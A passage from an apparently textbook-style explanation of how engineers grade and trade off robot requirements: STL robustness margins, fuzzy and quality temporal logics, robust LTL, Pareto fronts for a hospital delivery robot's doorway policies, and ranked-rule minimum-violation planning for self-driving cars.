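For someone starting now, PRISM's short textual models are easy to write and to show to an assessor. Storm can read them too, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build models in Python, extract policies, and analyse interval MDPs and POMDPs. Running the same small model through both tools and a simulator is an easy way to check all three. This will catch a wrong setting or a stopping error, but if the model wrongly lets the policy observe the person in the doorway, every tool that searches for the best policy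 will still return 0.992.

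## Measuring how well a single run meets a requirement

The doorway robot's 0.967 probability of a safe arrival is based on classing each delivery as either a success or a failure, so a delivery in which the robot squeezes past somebody's elbow counts the same as one in which it keeps well clear. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to score each run. Several scales are available, but a score of 0.9 means something different on each, and some scores support comparisons that others don't.

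### Margins in signal temporal logic

LTL formulas use labels, so they can't distinguish a distance of 0.49 m from a distance of zero if both are labelled "too close". Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas use the measurements themselves, comparing signals (quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed) with thresholds. STL's temporal operators can also include time limits. If d is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest person, "always at least half a metre from a person" is written G(d ≥ 0.5).

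An STL formula has a robustness value as well as a true-or-false verdict. This value measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed the idea for a closely related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals obey this rule, but one only just does, and a little noise makes it fail. Donzé and Maler's *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010) presents measures of how far a run is from satisfying or violating a property in time as well as in space.

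| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| d ≥ c | d(t) − c |
| d ≤ c | c − d(t) |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as one long "and" over the moments in the interval, and "eventually" as one long "or". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

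Suppose the ceiling camera records two passes at the doorway, with one reading a second.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | G(d ≥ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.8 | |
| Run A, margin | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| Run B, distance | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.9 | |
| Run B, margin | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.4 | −0.05 |

A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the run violates it. A value of zero can mean either. For example, if the closest distance is 0.5 m, the run scores zero on both G(d ≥ 0.5), which it satisfies, and G(d > 0.5), which it violates.

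### When a margin is large enough

The value also shows how large an error in the run can be without changing the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a run satisfies a formula with value ε, every run that stays within ε of it at all times also satisfies the formula. The same holds for violations.

If each of the camera's distances may be wrong by up to 0.10 m, the true value for run A lies between 0.02 and 0.22. The whole range is positive, so the robot kept its distance at the four recorded moments. For run B the range is −0.15 to 0.05, which includes both negative and positive values, so the verdict is undecided. A three-valued monitor is undecided because the run has not finished, but run B is over, and only a better measurement of its third state could decide the verdict.

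A run can also violate the requirement between readings. If the robot and the person can approach each other at 1 m/s, they could have come within 0.21 m of each other between the last two readings of run A and moved apart again. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a verdict on the samples carries over to the continuous signal. In essence, the signal must not be able to move further between two samples than the margin allows. Measurement error may use up 0.10 m of run A's margin, which leaves 0.02 m for movement. At ten readings a second, the distance could dip 0.05 m below the nearest reading, which is too much. At fifty readings a second, it could dip by only 0.01 m, so a lowest reading of 0.62 m would establish the property for the whole pass.

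The rules in the table can underestimate how much disturbance a run can tolerate. For instance, "d ≥ 0.5 or d ≤ 0.5" is true at any distance, so no disturbance can make it false, but the rules give it a value of only 0.12 when d is 0.62. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the rules never overestimate this tolerance.

The term "robustness" is slightly misleading because it suggests a quality of the robot. A large value on one run shows that the run was far from violating the requirement, but gives no assurance about other conditions, such as a wet floor. For this reason, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses the term "STL satisfaction value" and keeps "robustness" for how a system copes with deviations.

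Values for the same formula in the same unit are easy to compare. A margin of 0.24 m is twice a margin of 0.12 m and tolerates twice the measurement error. Values are no longer easy to compare once a formula mixes different quantities.

### Metres against seconds

Suppose the robot also has to reach the ward within 60 seconds, and the engineer scores this by the seconds to spare. One delivery has margins of 0.12 m and 8 seconds, and another has margins of 0.30 m and 0.2 seconds. If each delivery's score is the smaller of its two numbers, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.2, so the second looks better. With distances in centimetres, the first scores 8 and the second still scores 0.2. The change of unit reverses the ranking, although it cannot change the sign of either score.

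Let x be the robot's distance past the ward's threshold, in metres. Under the usual STL rules, a run's score for the formula F[0,60](x ≥ 0) is the largest x reached within the minute, regardless of how many seconds the robot had to spare. A robot that arrives after 55 seconds and rolls on for two metres scores 2, whereas one that arrives after 20 seconds and stops 0.1 metres inside the door scores 0.1.

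*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, a separate measure of how far a run could shift in time before the verdict changed. The first of these robots could have been 5 seconds later and the second 40 seconds later. An engineer can report the margins in metres and in seconds side by side, without converting one into the other.

If a program needs a single number, for example to search for the worst run, somebody has to decide how to weigh distance against time. The hospital might decide that 10 cm matters as much as 5 seconds. Dividing each margin by its tolerance turns 0.12 m and 8 seconds into 1.2 and 1.6, and 0.30 m and 0.2 seconds into 3 and 0.04. The first delivery is now better whichever units are used. The two tolerances are a judgement about the ward, so they belong in the specification, where the nurses can challenge them.

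### The worst moment and all the others

The minimum depends only on the worst moment of a run. The table adds two runs to the earlier pair. In run C the robot stays 0.62 m from the person throughout, and in run D it hits someone.

| Run | Distances | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 0.9, 0.62, 0.8 | +0.12 | 0.43 |
| B | 1.4, 0.7, 0.45, 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.62, 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
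| D | 2.0, 1.0, 0, 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The smallest margin is the same for runs A and C, although most people would find a robot that crowds them for the whole pass more unpleasant. It would also be −0.05 both for a robot that came too close for a moment and for one that followed a patient at 0.45 m for an hour. "Eventually" has the opposite fault, because its value depends only on the best moment. Run A scores +0.2 on F(d ≥ 1.2) because of its first reading, however close the robot comes afterwards.

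One possible remedy is to use an average. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) develop measures that do this. The plain average in the table separates run A from run C, but it gives run D the highest score. Its sign no longer shows whether a run meets the requirement, because a long stretch of good behaviour can outweigh a collision.

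Scores that measure the share of time in compliance can also hide brief but serious violations. A robot that keeps its distance from patients for 99.9% of an hour's driving could still have spent 3.6 seconds pressed against one.

It is safer to take the verdict from the smallest margin and use the average only to rank runs with the same verdict. Run A then ranks above run C, and both rank above B and D. For runs that violate the requirement, the closest distance and the time spent below the limit are worth reporting separately. The closest distances show that run D, which made contact, was worse than run B, which came within 0.45 m, even though the average ranks D higher.

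### Fuzzy requirements and RELAX

Some requirements are vague, such as keeping a comfortable distance from patients. Fuzzy logic represents a word like "comfortable" with a membership function, which assigns each measurement a degree between 0 and 1. For "comfortable distance", the function might be 0 up to 0.5 m and rise steadily to 1 at 1 m. The four readings of run A have degrees of 1, 0.8, 0.24 and 0.6. If "always" takes the smallest degree, as in STL, the run scores 0.24.

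*RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) presents a requirements language built on this idea for systems that adapt while they run. The language adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO to ordinary "shall" sentences, and defines each in a fuzzy temporal logic. For example, a membership function for "roughly 2" is 1 at 2 and falls to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5. The function for AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE is highest at the present moment and falls over time without reaching zero, so even a very late event satisfies the requirement a little.

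The language keeps some requirements strict. For each "shall" sentence, the team first asks whether the requirement must always hold. If so, it becomes an invariant and stays unchanged. Otherwise, the team records what is uncertain about the surroundings, which sensors can monitor it, how their readings relate to the actual conditions, and which other requirements would suffer or benefit. The team then adds a relaxing phrase only if the uncertainty is serious enough to need one.

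The case study is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old with high blood pressure. The requirement to raise an alarm if she shows no activity for some hours is an invariant. The requirement that her fridge recognise food packages is relaxed to AS MANY AS POSSIBLE, since some food has no electronic tag. With ten packages in the fridge, this requirement is met to degree 1 if the fridge detects all of them, 0 if it detects none, and a little below 1 if it detects eight. Mary's fluid intake has both kinds of requirement. It should be as close as possible to the ideal during the day, and it must reach a fixed minimum before bedtime.

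Run A's 0.24 means that it kept a comfortable distance to degree 0.24, not that it had a 24% chance of doing so. Whittle and colleagues explain that a probability concerns whether something belongs to a set, while a fuzzy degree concerns how much it belongs.

Degrees from the same membership function rank runs, but they don't distinguish between runs at either end of the scale. Both 1.4 m and 3 m count as fully comfortable, and both 0.45 m and a collision score 0, whereas STL gives the last two −0.05 and −0.50. The degrees also depend on the function chosen. If another hospital sets full comfort at 1.5 m, run A drops from 0.24 to 0.12 although the run is the same. Calling one run "twice as comfortable" as another therefore needs evidence that the function matches how people feel, perhaps from patients' ratings of recorded passes. The fuzzy study of the home-care robot also relies on scales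 of this kind.

### Quality between 0 and 1

Sometimes the measurements are plain labels and the grading lies in what the designer prefers. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, extend LTL so that a formula returns a satisfaction value between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a system should grant each request immediately and keep the grant for two steps. The formula is

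G(req → (grant ⊕¾ X grant))

where ⊕¾ is a weighted average that gives three quarters of the weight to its left side. If both grants always come, the value is 1. If the system grants immediately but only for one step, it is ¾, and if the grant comes one step late, it is ¼. "Always" takes the smallest value here as well, so one late grant among a thousand perfect ones brings the whole run down to ¼.

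Another operator multiplies the value of part of a formula by a constant. In *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, Almagor, Avni and Kupferman use it to make a grant in the next step worth 1 and a later grant worth ½. The designer chooses these constants based only on their own priorities. The logic can also give vacuous satisfaction a low score. An example in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016) caps the value of a run without requests at ¼.

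To account for delays, Almagor and colleagues add a discounted "eventually", whose value shrinks with waiting time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, reaching the ward scores 0.81 after two minutes and 0.59 after five. If the designer also gives 0.5 for leaving the linen at the nurses' station straight away, a six-minute delivery to the ward scores higher than that, at 0.53, but a seven-minute delivery scores lower, at 0.48. The designer may never have considered that case, so it is sensible to work out a few such comparisons and show them to ward staff before adopting the formula.

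Values from one formula can therefore rank any two runs, though the ranking is only as good as the constants. The logic does not define a comparison between values from different formulas, so a score of ¾ on the grants and ½ on the linen does not mean that the run handled the grants better.

How hard it is to analyse a formula depends on its operators. With only weights and averages, model checking is in the same complexity class as for LTL, provided the functions are easy to compute. Deciding whether a discounted formula reaches a given threshold is also no harder than for LTL if the discount is exponential. But combining discounting with averages makes model checking undecidable.

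Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, criticise such logics for allowing more than one definition of "and". At least three are common for values a and b between 0 and 1: the minimum, the product a · b, and the larger of 0 and a + b − 1. If a robot meets ten requirements to 0.9 each, its overall score is 0.9 with the minimum, 0.35 with the product, and 0 with the third definition. A reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell which definition the engineer used.

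### Five truth values for "always"

Tabuada and Neider's own logic, robust LTL, doesn't require the designer to supply numbers. It takes an ordinary LTL formula and grades the ways of violating it. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes four ways of violating "always p", in which p is violated finitely often, infinitely often, almost always or always. The truth value of "always p" has four digits, which give the ordinary LTL verdicts on G p, F G p, G F p and F p in that order.

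| Value | Strongest formula that still holds | What p does over an infinite run |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | G p | true at every state |
| 0111 | F G p | false for a while, then true for ever |
| 0011 | G F p | true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | F p | true at some states, then false for ever |
| 0000 | none | never true |

Let p be "at least half a metre from everyone". If a robot comes too close while it is learning the corridor but never again, the value is 0111. If it occasionally comes too close and never stops doing so, the value is 0011. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) defends the choice of five values with a standard classification of temporal properties, in which "always p" is a safety property.

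The same steps apply to larger formulas, such as G(call → F answer), which requires the robot to answer every call from the staff. At 0111, some call goes unanswered, but if calls keep coming for ever, so do answers. At 0011, the robot eventually stops answering although new calls keep coming from time to time. Tabuada and Neider point out that the weakened versions are well-known fairness conditions, and take this as a sign that the scale is natural.

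These values are grades in a fixed order, like "good" and "poor", so arithmetic on them is meaningless. The step from 1111 to 0111 can't be treated as equal to the next step, and the average of two grades is undefined. The grades also don't measure how badly or how often a run violates the requirement. A run with one violation and a run with a million both get 0111 if the violations eventually stop, and a collision gets the same grade as passing at a distance of 0.49 m.

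The logic uses the minimum for "and" because, as Tabuada and Neider argue, any other standard definition would make some combinations worse than each of their parts. Suppose the robot is too close and too fast in the first state only. "Always far enough" and "always slow enough" both have the value 0111, and their combination should too, since both problems end after that state. However, the minimum doesn't indicate how many requirements failed.

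Tabuada and Neider designed the logic mainly for contracts, such as "if the floor is always dry, the robot always keeps its distance". In LTL, a single spilt cup of tea violates the assumption, and the robot never has to keep its distance again. In robust LTL, the contract has the value 1111 only if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. If the floor is wet for a while and then stays dry, the robot must eventually keep its distance for good. If the floor keeps alternating between wet and dry, the robot must at least keep returning to a proper distance.

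A test recording can rarely establish a run's grade, because the middle grades depend on what happens infinitely often. Once p has been true at one state and false at another, the value is 0111, 0011 or 0001, and no finite recording can narrow it down further. The scale is useful for analysing a model or building a controller. The computation needed grows much as it does for LTL, exponentially with formula size for verification and doubly exponentially for synthesis.

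### Should requirements be graded at all?

Chopra (2011), in *Requirements-Driven Adaptation*, argues that requirements should stay hard. A good requirement is "crisp", meaning that someone watching the system operate can tell when it fails to comply. An example is "The coolant flow shall not drop below 3,000 gallons per second". The fridge's AS MANY AS POSSIBLE requirement is not crisp, because even a fridge that never checked its contents could not be shown to violate it. If engineers cannot detect a failure, they cannot trace its cause and prevent it from happening again.

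Chopra asks for properties that have what temporal logic calls bad prefixes, which are finite beginnings of a run after which a violation is certain, and so rejects every requirement that something happen "eventually" without a time limit.

When a requirement cannot always hold, Chopra would state the conditions under which it applies. Mary's fridge must recognise every package in normal operation, but not during a power failure, when the backup generator powers the alarm. At the doorway, the rule might set a crisp minimum distance from people of 1 m, or 0.5 m while a patient's bed is coming through. Chopra accepts flexibility within fixed limits, such as a coolant flow between 2,800 and 3,200 gallons per second, and also accepts giving the system several ways to meet a goal. If users call a requirement non-critical, they mean only that they will tolerate a violation, which should still be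 recorded.

Whittle and colleagues had already argued against listing the exceptions, because the list grows into a tree of alternative requirements and still contains only situations that somebody anticipated. A relaxed requirement specifies where the system may fall short and leaves the system to work out how, including in circumstances nobody foresaw. Chopra considers this unrealistic. The Fukushima nuclear plant had elaborate safety systems and simulated threat scenarios, but its designers had not planned for an earthquake and a tsunami of that strength together.

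Tabuada and Neider give another reply that doesn't depend on a system coping with the unforeseen. Designers never know the real surroundings completely, so the stated conditions are bound to fail at some point, and an ordinary "if … then" requirement then requires nothing. The rule for beds and corridors, for example, would impose no requirement during a fire drill. Robust LTL at least limits how much the guarantee can weaken. However, it does not resolve Chopra's own complaint, because an observer cannot check its middle grades on a finite run.

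Chopra has the better case on the wording of requirements. We can't show that a fridge violated AS MANY AS POSSIBLE by recognising eight packages out of ten unless we know whether it could have recognised nine. The fuzzy degree doesn't help, because it depends only on how many packages the fridge recognised. A team can repair the requirement by demanding at least eight out of ten by midnight, but that is a hard requirement with a tolerance, which Chopra allows.

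The crispness test is too strict in other cases. Chopra also rejects "the backup pump shall be operational 98% of the time" because the number of observations has no limit. The same reasoning would rule out every probabilistic requirement, including the hospital's 0.95 probability of a safe arrival. No finite record can logically contradict such a requirement, but finding the pump down at 50 of 100 independent inspections would be strong evidence against the 98%. Chopra concedes that testing and verification in general yield only confidence that a system complies, and a statistical test can provide that too.

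Grading is also useful after the requirement has become hard. If the robot's smallest margin falls from 0.30 m to 0.22 m to 0.12 m over three weeks, a record of verdicts shows only three passes, while the falling margin suggests that somebody should check the brake.

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* combines a pass-or-fail verdict on each specification with an order of preference among the specifications. In its home robot example, six possible speed limits and ten possible time limits for serving the user give 60 specifications. One specification is weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. A run's grade is the strongest specification, or set of specifications, that it meets. If the doorway requirement had similar levels at 1 m, 0.75 m and 0.5 m, run A would meet only the 0.5 m level.

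When a requirement limits two attributes, its versions cannot always be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a speed limit of 2 with a time limit of 8 is neither weaker nor stronger than a speed limit of 5 with a time limit of 4, because the first is stricter on speed and the second is stricter on time. The method leaves such pairs unranked, so nobody has to decide how to trade speed against time until they need to choose between the two.

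## Choosing a design when requirements cannot all be met in full

Margins and degrees score what a robot did on one run. An engineer, however, has to choose between designs, and the design that does best on one requirement often does badly on another. At the doorway, for example, the robot can avoid more conflicts by looking more carefully, but this takes time it could use for another attempt.

### Looking once or looking twice

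Suppose each delivery allows three time units at the doorway. A single look takes one unit and has the same probabilities as before. A double look takes two units and gives two readings, and the robot goes only if both are "clear". Assume that the readings err independently and that anyone in the doorway stays there throughout the double look. A double look then ends in safe passage with probability 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648, in conflict with probability 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005, and in waiting with probability 0.3515.

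If the robot looks twice and still has to wait, it has one unit left for a single look. The overall probability of a safe arrival is therefore 0.648 + 0.3515 × 0.72 ≈ 0.901, and the overall conflict probability is 0.0005 + 0.3515 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0040. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Policy | Safe arrival | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| once, once, once | 0.967 | 0.0134 |
| once, once, then stop | 0.914 | 0.0127 |
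| once, then twice | 0.895 | 0.0101 |
| once, then stop | 0.720 | 0.0100 |
| twice, then once | 0.901 | 0.0040 |
| twice, then stop | 0.648 | 0.0005 |
| never go | 0 | 0 |

"Once, then twice" is never worth choosing, because "twice, then once" arrives more often and causes fewer conflicts. Looking once is riskier than looking twice, and putting the single look second exposes only the 35% of deliveries that are still waiting to that risk, instead of all of them. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. "Twice, then once" dominates both "once, then twice" and "once, then stop".

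The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Among these, a policy with more safe arrivals also has more conflicts, so choosing one requires a further preference, such as a limit on conflicts. If the hospital accepts a conflict probability of at most 0.005, the best fixed policy is "twice, then once".

The robot can do slightly better by picking its policy at random before each delivery. If it looks once each time on a share p of deliveries and uses "twice, then once" on the rest, the conflict probability is 0.00402 + 0.00941p. This reaches 0.005 when p is about 0.10, which raises the probability of a safe arrival to 0.908. On a chart of the two probabilities, mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them. "Once, once, then stop" lies below such a line, so it is no longer on the front when the robot can randomise. A mixture with the same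 conflict probability gives a safe arrival with probability 0.962 instead of 0.914.

PRISM and Storm can both search for policies under several objectives. As *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* explains, a tool can optimise one objective while satisfying the others, or compute the whole Pareto front. One published front for a mobile robot shows the trade-offs between avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy.

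The choice at the doorway depends on inputs that are less certain than they appear in the table. If the sensor's miss rate is 0.113, the upper end of the interval from 100 trials, "twice, then once" has a conflict probability of about 0.010, twice the cap. "Twice, then stop" would still be within the cap, at 0.0025. The independence of the two readings matters even more. If the second reading always repeated the first one's error, a double look would be slower than a single look and no more accurate, and "twice, then once" would have the same figures as "once, once, then stop".

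### Ordering designs by what they allow

In two studies, a team in Bristol made this kind of choice for a home-care robot, with many more candidate designs. The designer wants tight limits on the robot's speed and service time, but these may prevent the robot from reaching its user.

Each set of limits is a specification, and loosening a limit weakens the specification. Formally, a specification is a function f that marks action u in state x as allowed (f(x, u) = 1) or forbidden (f(x, u) = 0), and f weakens f′ if f(x, u) ≥ f′(x, u) for every x and u.

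Weakening a specification never lowers the best achievable probability of success, and it never improves compliance with a graded requirement such as "slow". A designer who needs a certain probability of success therefore only has to consider the strongest specifications that can be met with that probability. These form a boundary much like a Pareto front.

In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, a robot must reach a user who has memory loss and wanders at random over a 7 × 7 grid. Each move uses one unit of the robot's battery charge. The team analysed its 60 specifications for each of nine starting charges, from 25 units down to 1. In each case, PRISM computed the robot's probability of reaching the user in time from each starting state under the best controller, and the team took the lowest of these probabilities.

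With both limits at 1, the robot could not meet the requirement at any charge. With more than 5 units of charge, three designs on the boundary were acceptable:

- speed limit 4 and time limit 4
- speed limit 3 and time limit 5
- speed limit 2 and time limit 6

None of these is a weakening of another, so the order does not rank them. The team preferred the last one because a slower robot is safer, which is a judgement about people and not a result from PRISM. Readers can compare it with the other two designs to see what the team gave up.

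Such an analysis can also reveal a "cliff edge". Once the speed limit is high enough that success is almost certain, raising it further gains almost nothing. The designer should stay well away from any point where a small change to the limits makes failure very likely.

When a design is judged by its worst starting state, one awkward start can determine its figure, even if a designer might tolerate that start or remove it by moving the charger. The team therefore suggests also looking at the average over all starting states. It acknowledges that the results are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model of the user, which need to be based on evidence or expert knowledge.

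### One design with scores of 0.03 and 0.82

In their follow-up study, Morse and colleagues added a limit on the energy margin, the charge at which the robot must return to its charger. With ten time limits, six speed limits and nine energy margins, there were 10 × 6 × 9 = 540 candidate designs. The user moved north, south, east or west or stood still, each with probability 0.2. PRISM took between ten seconds and a minute per design to compute the highest probability of reaching the user within the time limit. (The paper's printed formulas for lower and upper probability are swapped, but its text makes clear that it uses the maximum.)

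The other half of the method grades each design with fuzzy membership curves. Speed has two curves, both based on a collision-risk score from 1 to 25. Under the "Sigmoid" curve, a speed limit below 3 is highly desirable and a limit of 5 is very undesirable, while the "Linear" curve declines steadily. Service time has three curves, "Very Fast", "Fast" and "Medium", which represent increasingly patient users. The energy margin has a single curve, on which 3 or less is highly desirable and anything above 8 is highly undesirable. A design's overall score is the lowest of its three grades.

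Morse and colleagues then kept the designs with a probability of at least 0.9 and selected those with the highest score. The table gives each selected design as time limit, speed limit and energy margin.

| Speed curve | Service-time curve | Selected designs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Very Fast | (5, 4, 4), (5, 4, 5) | 0.0286 |
| Sigmoid | Medium | (5, 4, 4), (6, 3, 4), (6, 4, 4) | 0.8176 |
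| Linear | Very Fast | (4, 5, 4), (4, 5, 5) | 0.1353 |
| Linear | Fast | (5, 4, 4), (5, 4, 5) | 0.5 |
| Linear | Medium | (5, 4, 4), (6, 3, 4), (6, 4, 4) | 0.8176 |

The design (5, 4, 4) scores 0.0286 in the first row and 0.8176 in the second, although the robot, the user, the speed curve and the probability of success are the same in both. The scores differ only because the designer assumes a different level of patience in the user, so a report that gave only the score could make this design look very poor or very good.

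The choice of design varies less than the score across the five combinations, four of which select (5, 4, 4). In the exception, the user is in a hurry and the Linear curve is lenient about speed, so a faster robot with a shorter time limit scores best. If an impatient user and a patient one lead to the same design, the team can choose it without settling which curve is right, but needs to settle that before telling anyone that the design is "82% satisfactory".

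Designs tie in the table because each is scored by its lowest degree. The design (6, 4, 4) is a weakening of (6, 3, 4), since it allows a higher speed and is otherwise identical, but both score 0.8176. All three designs in that row have an energy margin of 4, which probably determines the score regardless of the difference in speed. The weakening order breaks such ties by removing (6, 4, 4), (5, 4, 5) and (4, 5, 5), each of which ties with a stronger design.

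The 0.9 threshold applies to the best possible controller, which always has the user's location because the model is an MDP. If the model is right, no controller can bring a design that falls below the threshold up to it, so those designs are ruled out. A design above the threshold is only a candidate until someone has built a controller that locates the user with real sensors and checked that its probability also meets the threshold.

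### Breaking the least important rule

The Bristol studies choose the limits before the robot goes into service. Sometimes requirements conflict only on the road, as when a car meets a broken-down vehicle and must either cross a line or stop indefinitely. An ordinary synthesis program would report that no plan satisfies all the rules, whereas minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks them least.

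An early method, from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), gives each LTL formula a reward and finds the run with the largest total reward for satisfied formulas. It does this without separately trying each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n formulas that a plan might satisfy. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that satisfies formulas in order of importance and stops at the first one it cannot satisfy, even if it could have satisfied later ones.

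When rewards are added together, several minor rules can outweigh a major one. If "touch nobody" earns 5 and two rules about punctuality earn 3 each, a plan that touches somebody but arrives on time earns 6, which beats the 5 earned by a plan that touches nobody but arrives late. To prevent this, the designer has to make the reward for each rule larger than the sum of the rewards for all less important rules. All-or-nothing rewards also give the same score to a car that crosses the line for a second and one that drives on the wrong side for an hour. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) therefore uses weighted automata to measure how unsafe a run is, and reports a trial on an autonomous vehicle.

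Rewards can represent usefulness as well as compliance with rules. The restaurant robot in *Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) should serve food while it is hot but also keep its battery charged. Each requirement has a reward, each action may have a penalty, such as 10 for moving to the kitchen, and the software computes the policy with the best long-term total. This lets the robot plan ahead, for instance by waiting in the dining area, where orders are likely. Someone must first set these values, and so decide how much serving a hot meal matters compared with avoiding trips to the kitchen.

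### Ranked rules for driving

Ranking requirements avoids the need to set an exchange rate between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a run violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the function might be the time spent above the limit. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that the car still brakes when a collision is unavoidable.

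A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If every rule is ranked against every other, this is lexicographic order, in which the highest-ranked rule that the two runs violate to different degrees decides between them. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. For instance, a car might pass a parked vehicle closely while staying in its lane, or cross the line to keep its distance. If lane keeping and clearance are unranked, neither path counts as better. In the team's experiments, the planner stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

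*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Each requirement has a whole-number violation cost, which is 0 when the requirement is met.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
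|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| stays in the lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Comparing the columns from left to right eliminates the last path on collision and the fourth on progress, although the fourth never leaves the lane. The other three tie on collision and progress, so the choice depends on the lane rule, which favours the path where the car passes the obstacle and returns to its lane.

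The combined cost is 32 times the collision cost, plus 4 times the progress cost, plus the lane cost. These weights exactly reproduce the ranking because each cost has a maximum. The lane cost is at most 3, so it can never outweigh one step of progress, which counts for 4. The progress cost is at most 6, so the two lower rules together contribute at most 27, which is less than the 32 for one collision. An ordinary planner can minimise this single number. The usual alternative optimises the rules one after another, holding the higher-ranked results fixed each time, and requires a lot of computation as rules are added.

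Using whole numbers also keeps tiny differences from deciding which path is chosen. With exact scores, where lower is better, a path that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next beats one that scores 3.006 and 2. Few people would want a difference of 0.001 to override everything else. Halder and colleagues round scores into intervals to remove such differences.

Rounding can also reverse an order. The path in the table that gets furthest is slightly better on progress than the one above it, so it would win under exact ranks. But both fall into the same interval, and the lane rule then puts the path that gets furthest behind the other. Halder and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 10,000 random problems with eight ranked rules each. More intervals brought the results closer to exact ranking, and a limited number was enough for a good approximation. A closer match is not always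 the aim, because exact ranking was too sensitive.

The rules themselves can also contain weights. The first two paths in the table go equally far outside the lane, so a measure based on the largest deviation cannot distinguish them. Halder and colleagues add to this measure the duration of the violation, multiplied by a constant that the designer picks. A small constant favours a longer but narrower excursion. Censi and colleagues allow equally ranked rules to be combined in a weighted sum, and in one of their experiments, changing the weighting constant changed where the car moved into the next lane.

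Halder and colleagues' planner, which can produce plans that break rules, runs only after a normal planner, and possibly a repair step, has failed to satisfy every rule. A safety operator or an automatic check should then approve the plan. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

### Who decides the ranking

Official rules rarely include a complete ranking of their requirements. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) finds an implicit hierarchy in the UK Highway Code but doesn't build it into its software, which distinguishes only standard driving from emergencies. If two "should" rules conflict, the car may obey either one or neither.

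One fixed ranking may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance, predictability to others and passenger comfort. The order of the groups can change with the driving context, and the published orders serve only as baselines. This is more realistic than a single list, but which rule is relaxed then depends partly on the software that recognises the context. If that software mistakes a school street for an ordinary one, the car will apply the wrong ranking.

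Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider the order of the groups open to debate, except that human safety comes first, and they argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability.

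Another of their experiments supports that argument. By the planner's estimate, two vehicles have appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and are moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 metres to stop, which would be too far even if the other vehicles were stationary. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and so the impact is slower. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. Ranking collisions by liability therefore leads to a harder impact in exchange for not being at fault, which a passenger told only that "avoiding collisions comes first" would probably not expect.

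### What weights, ranks and caps can hide

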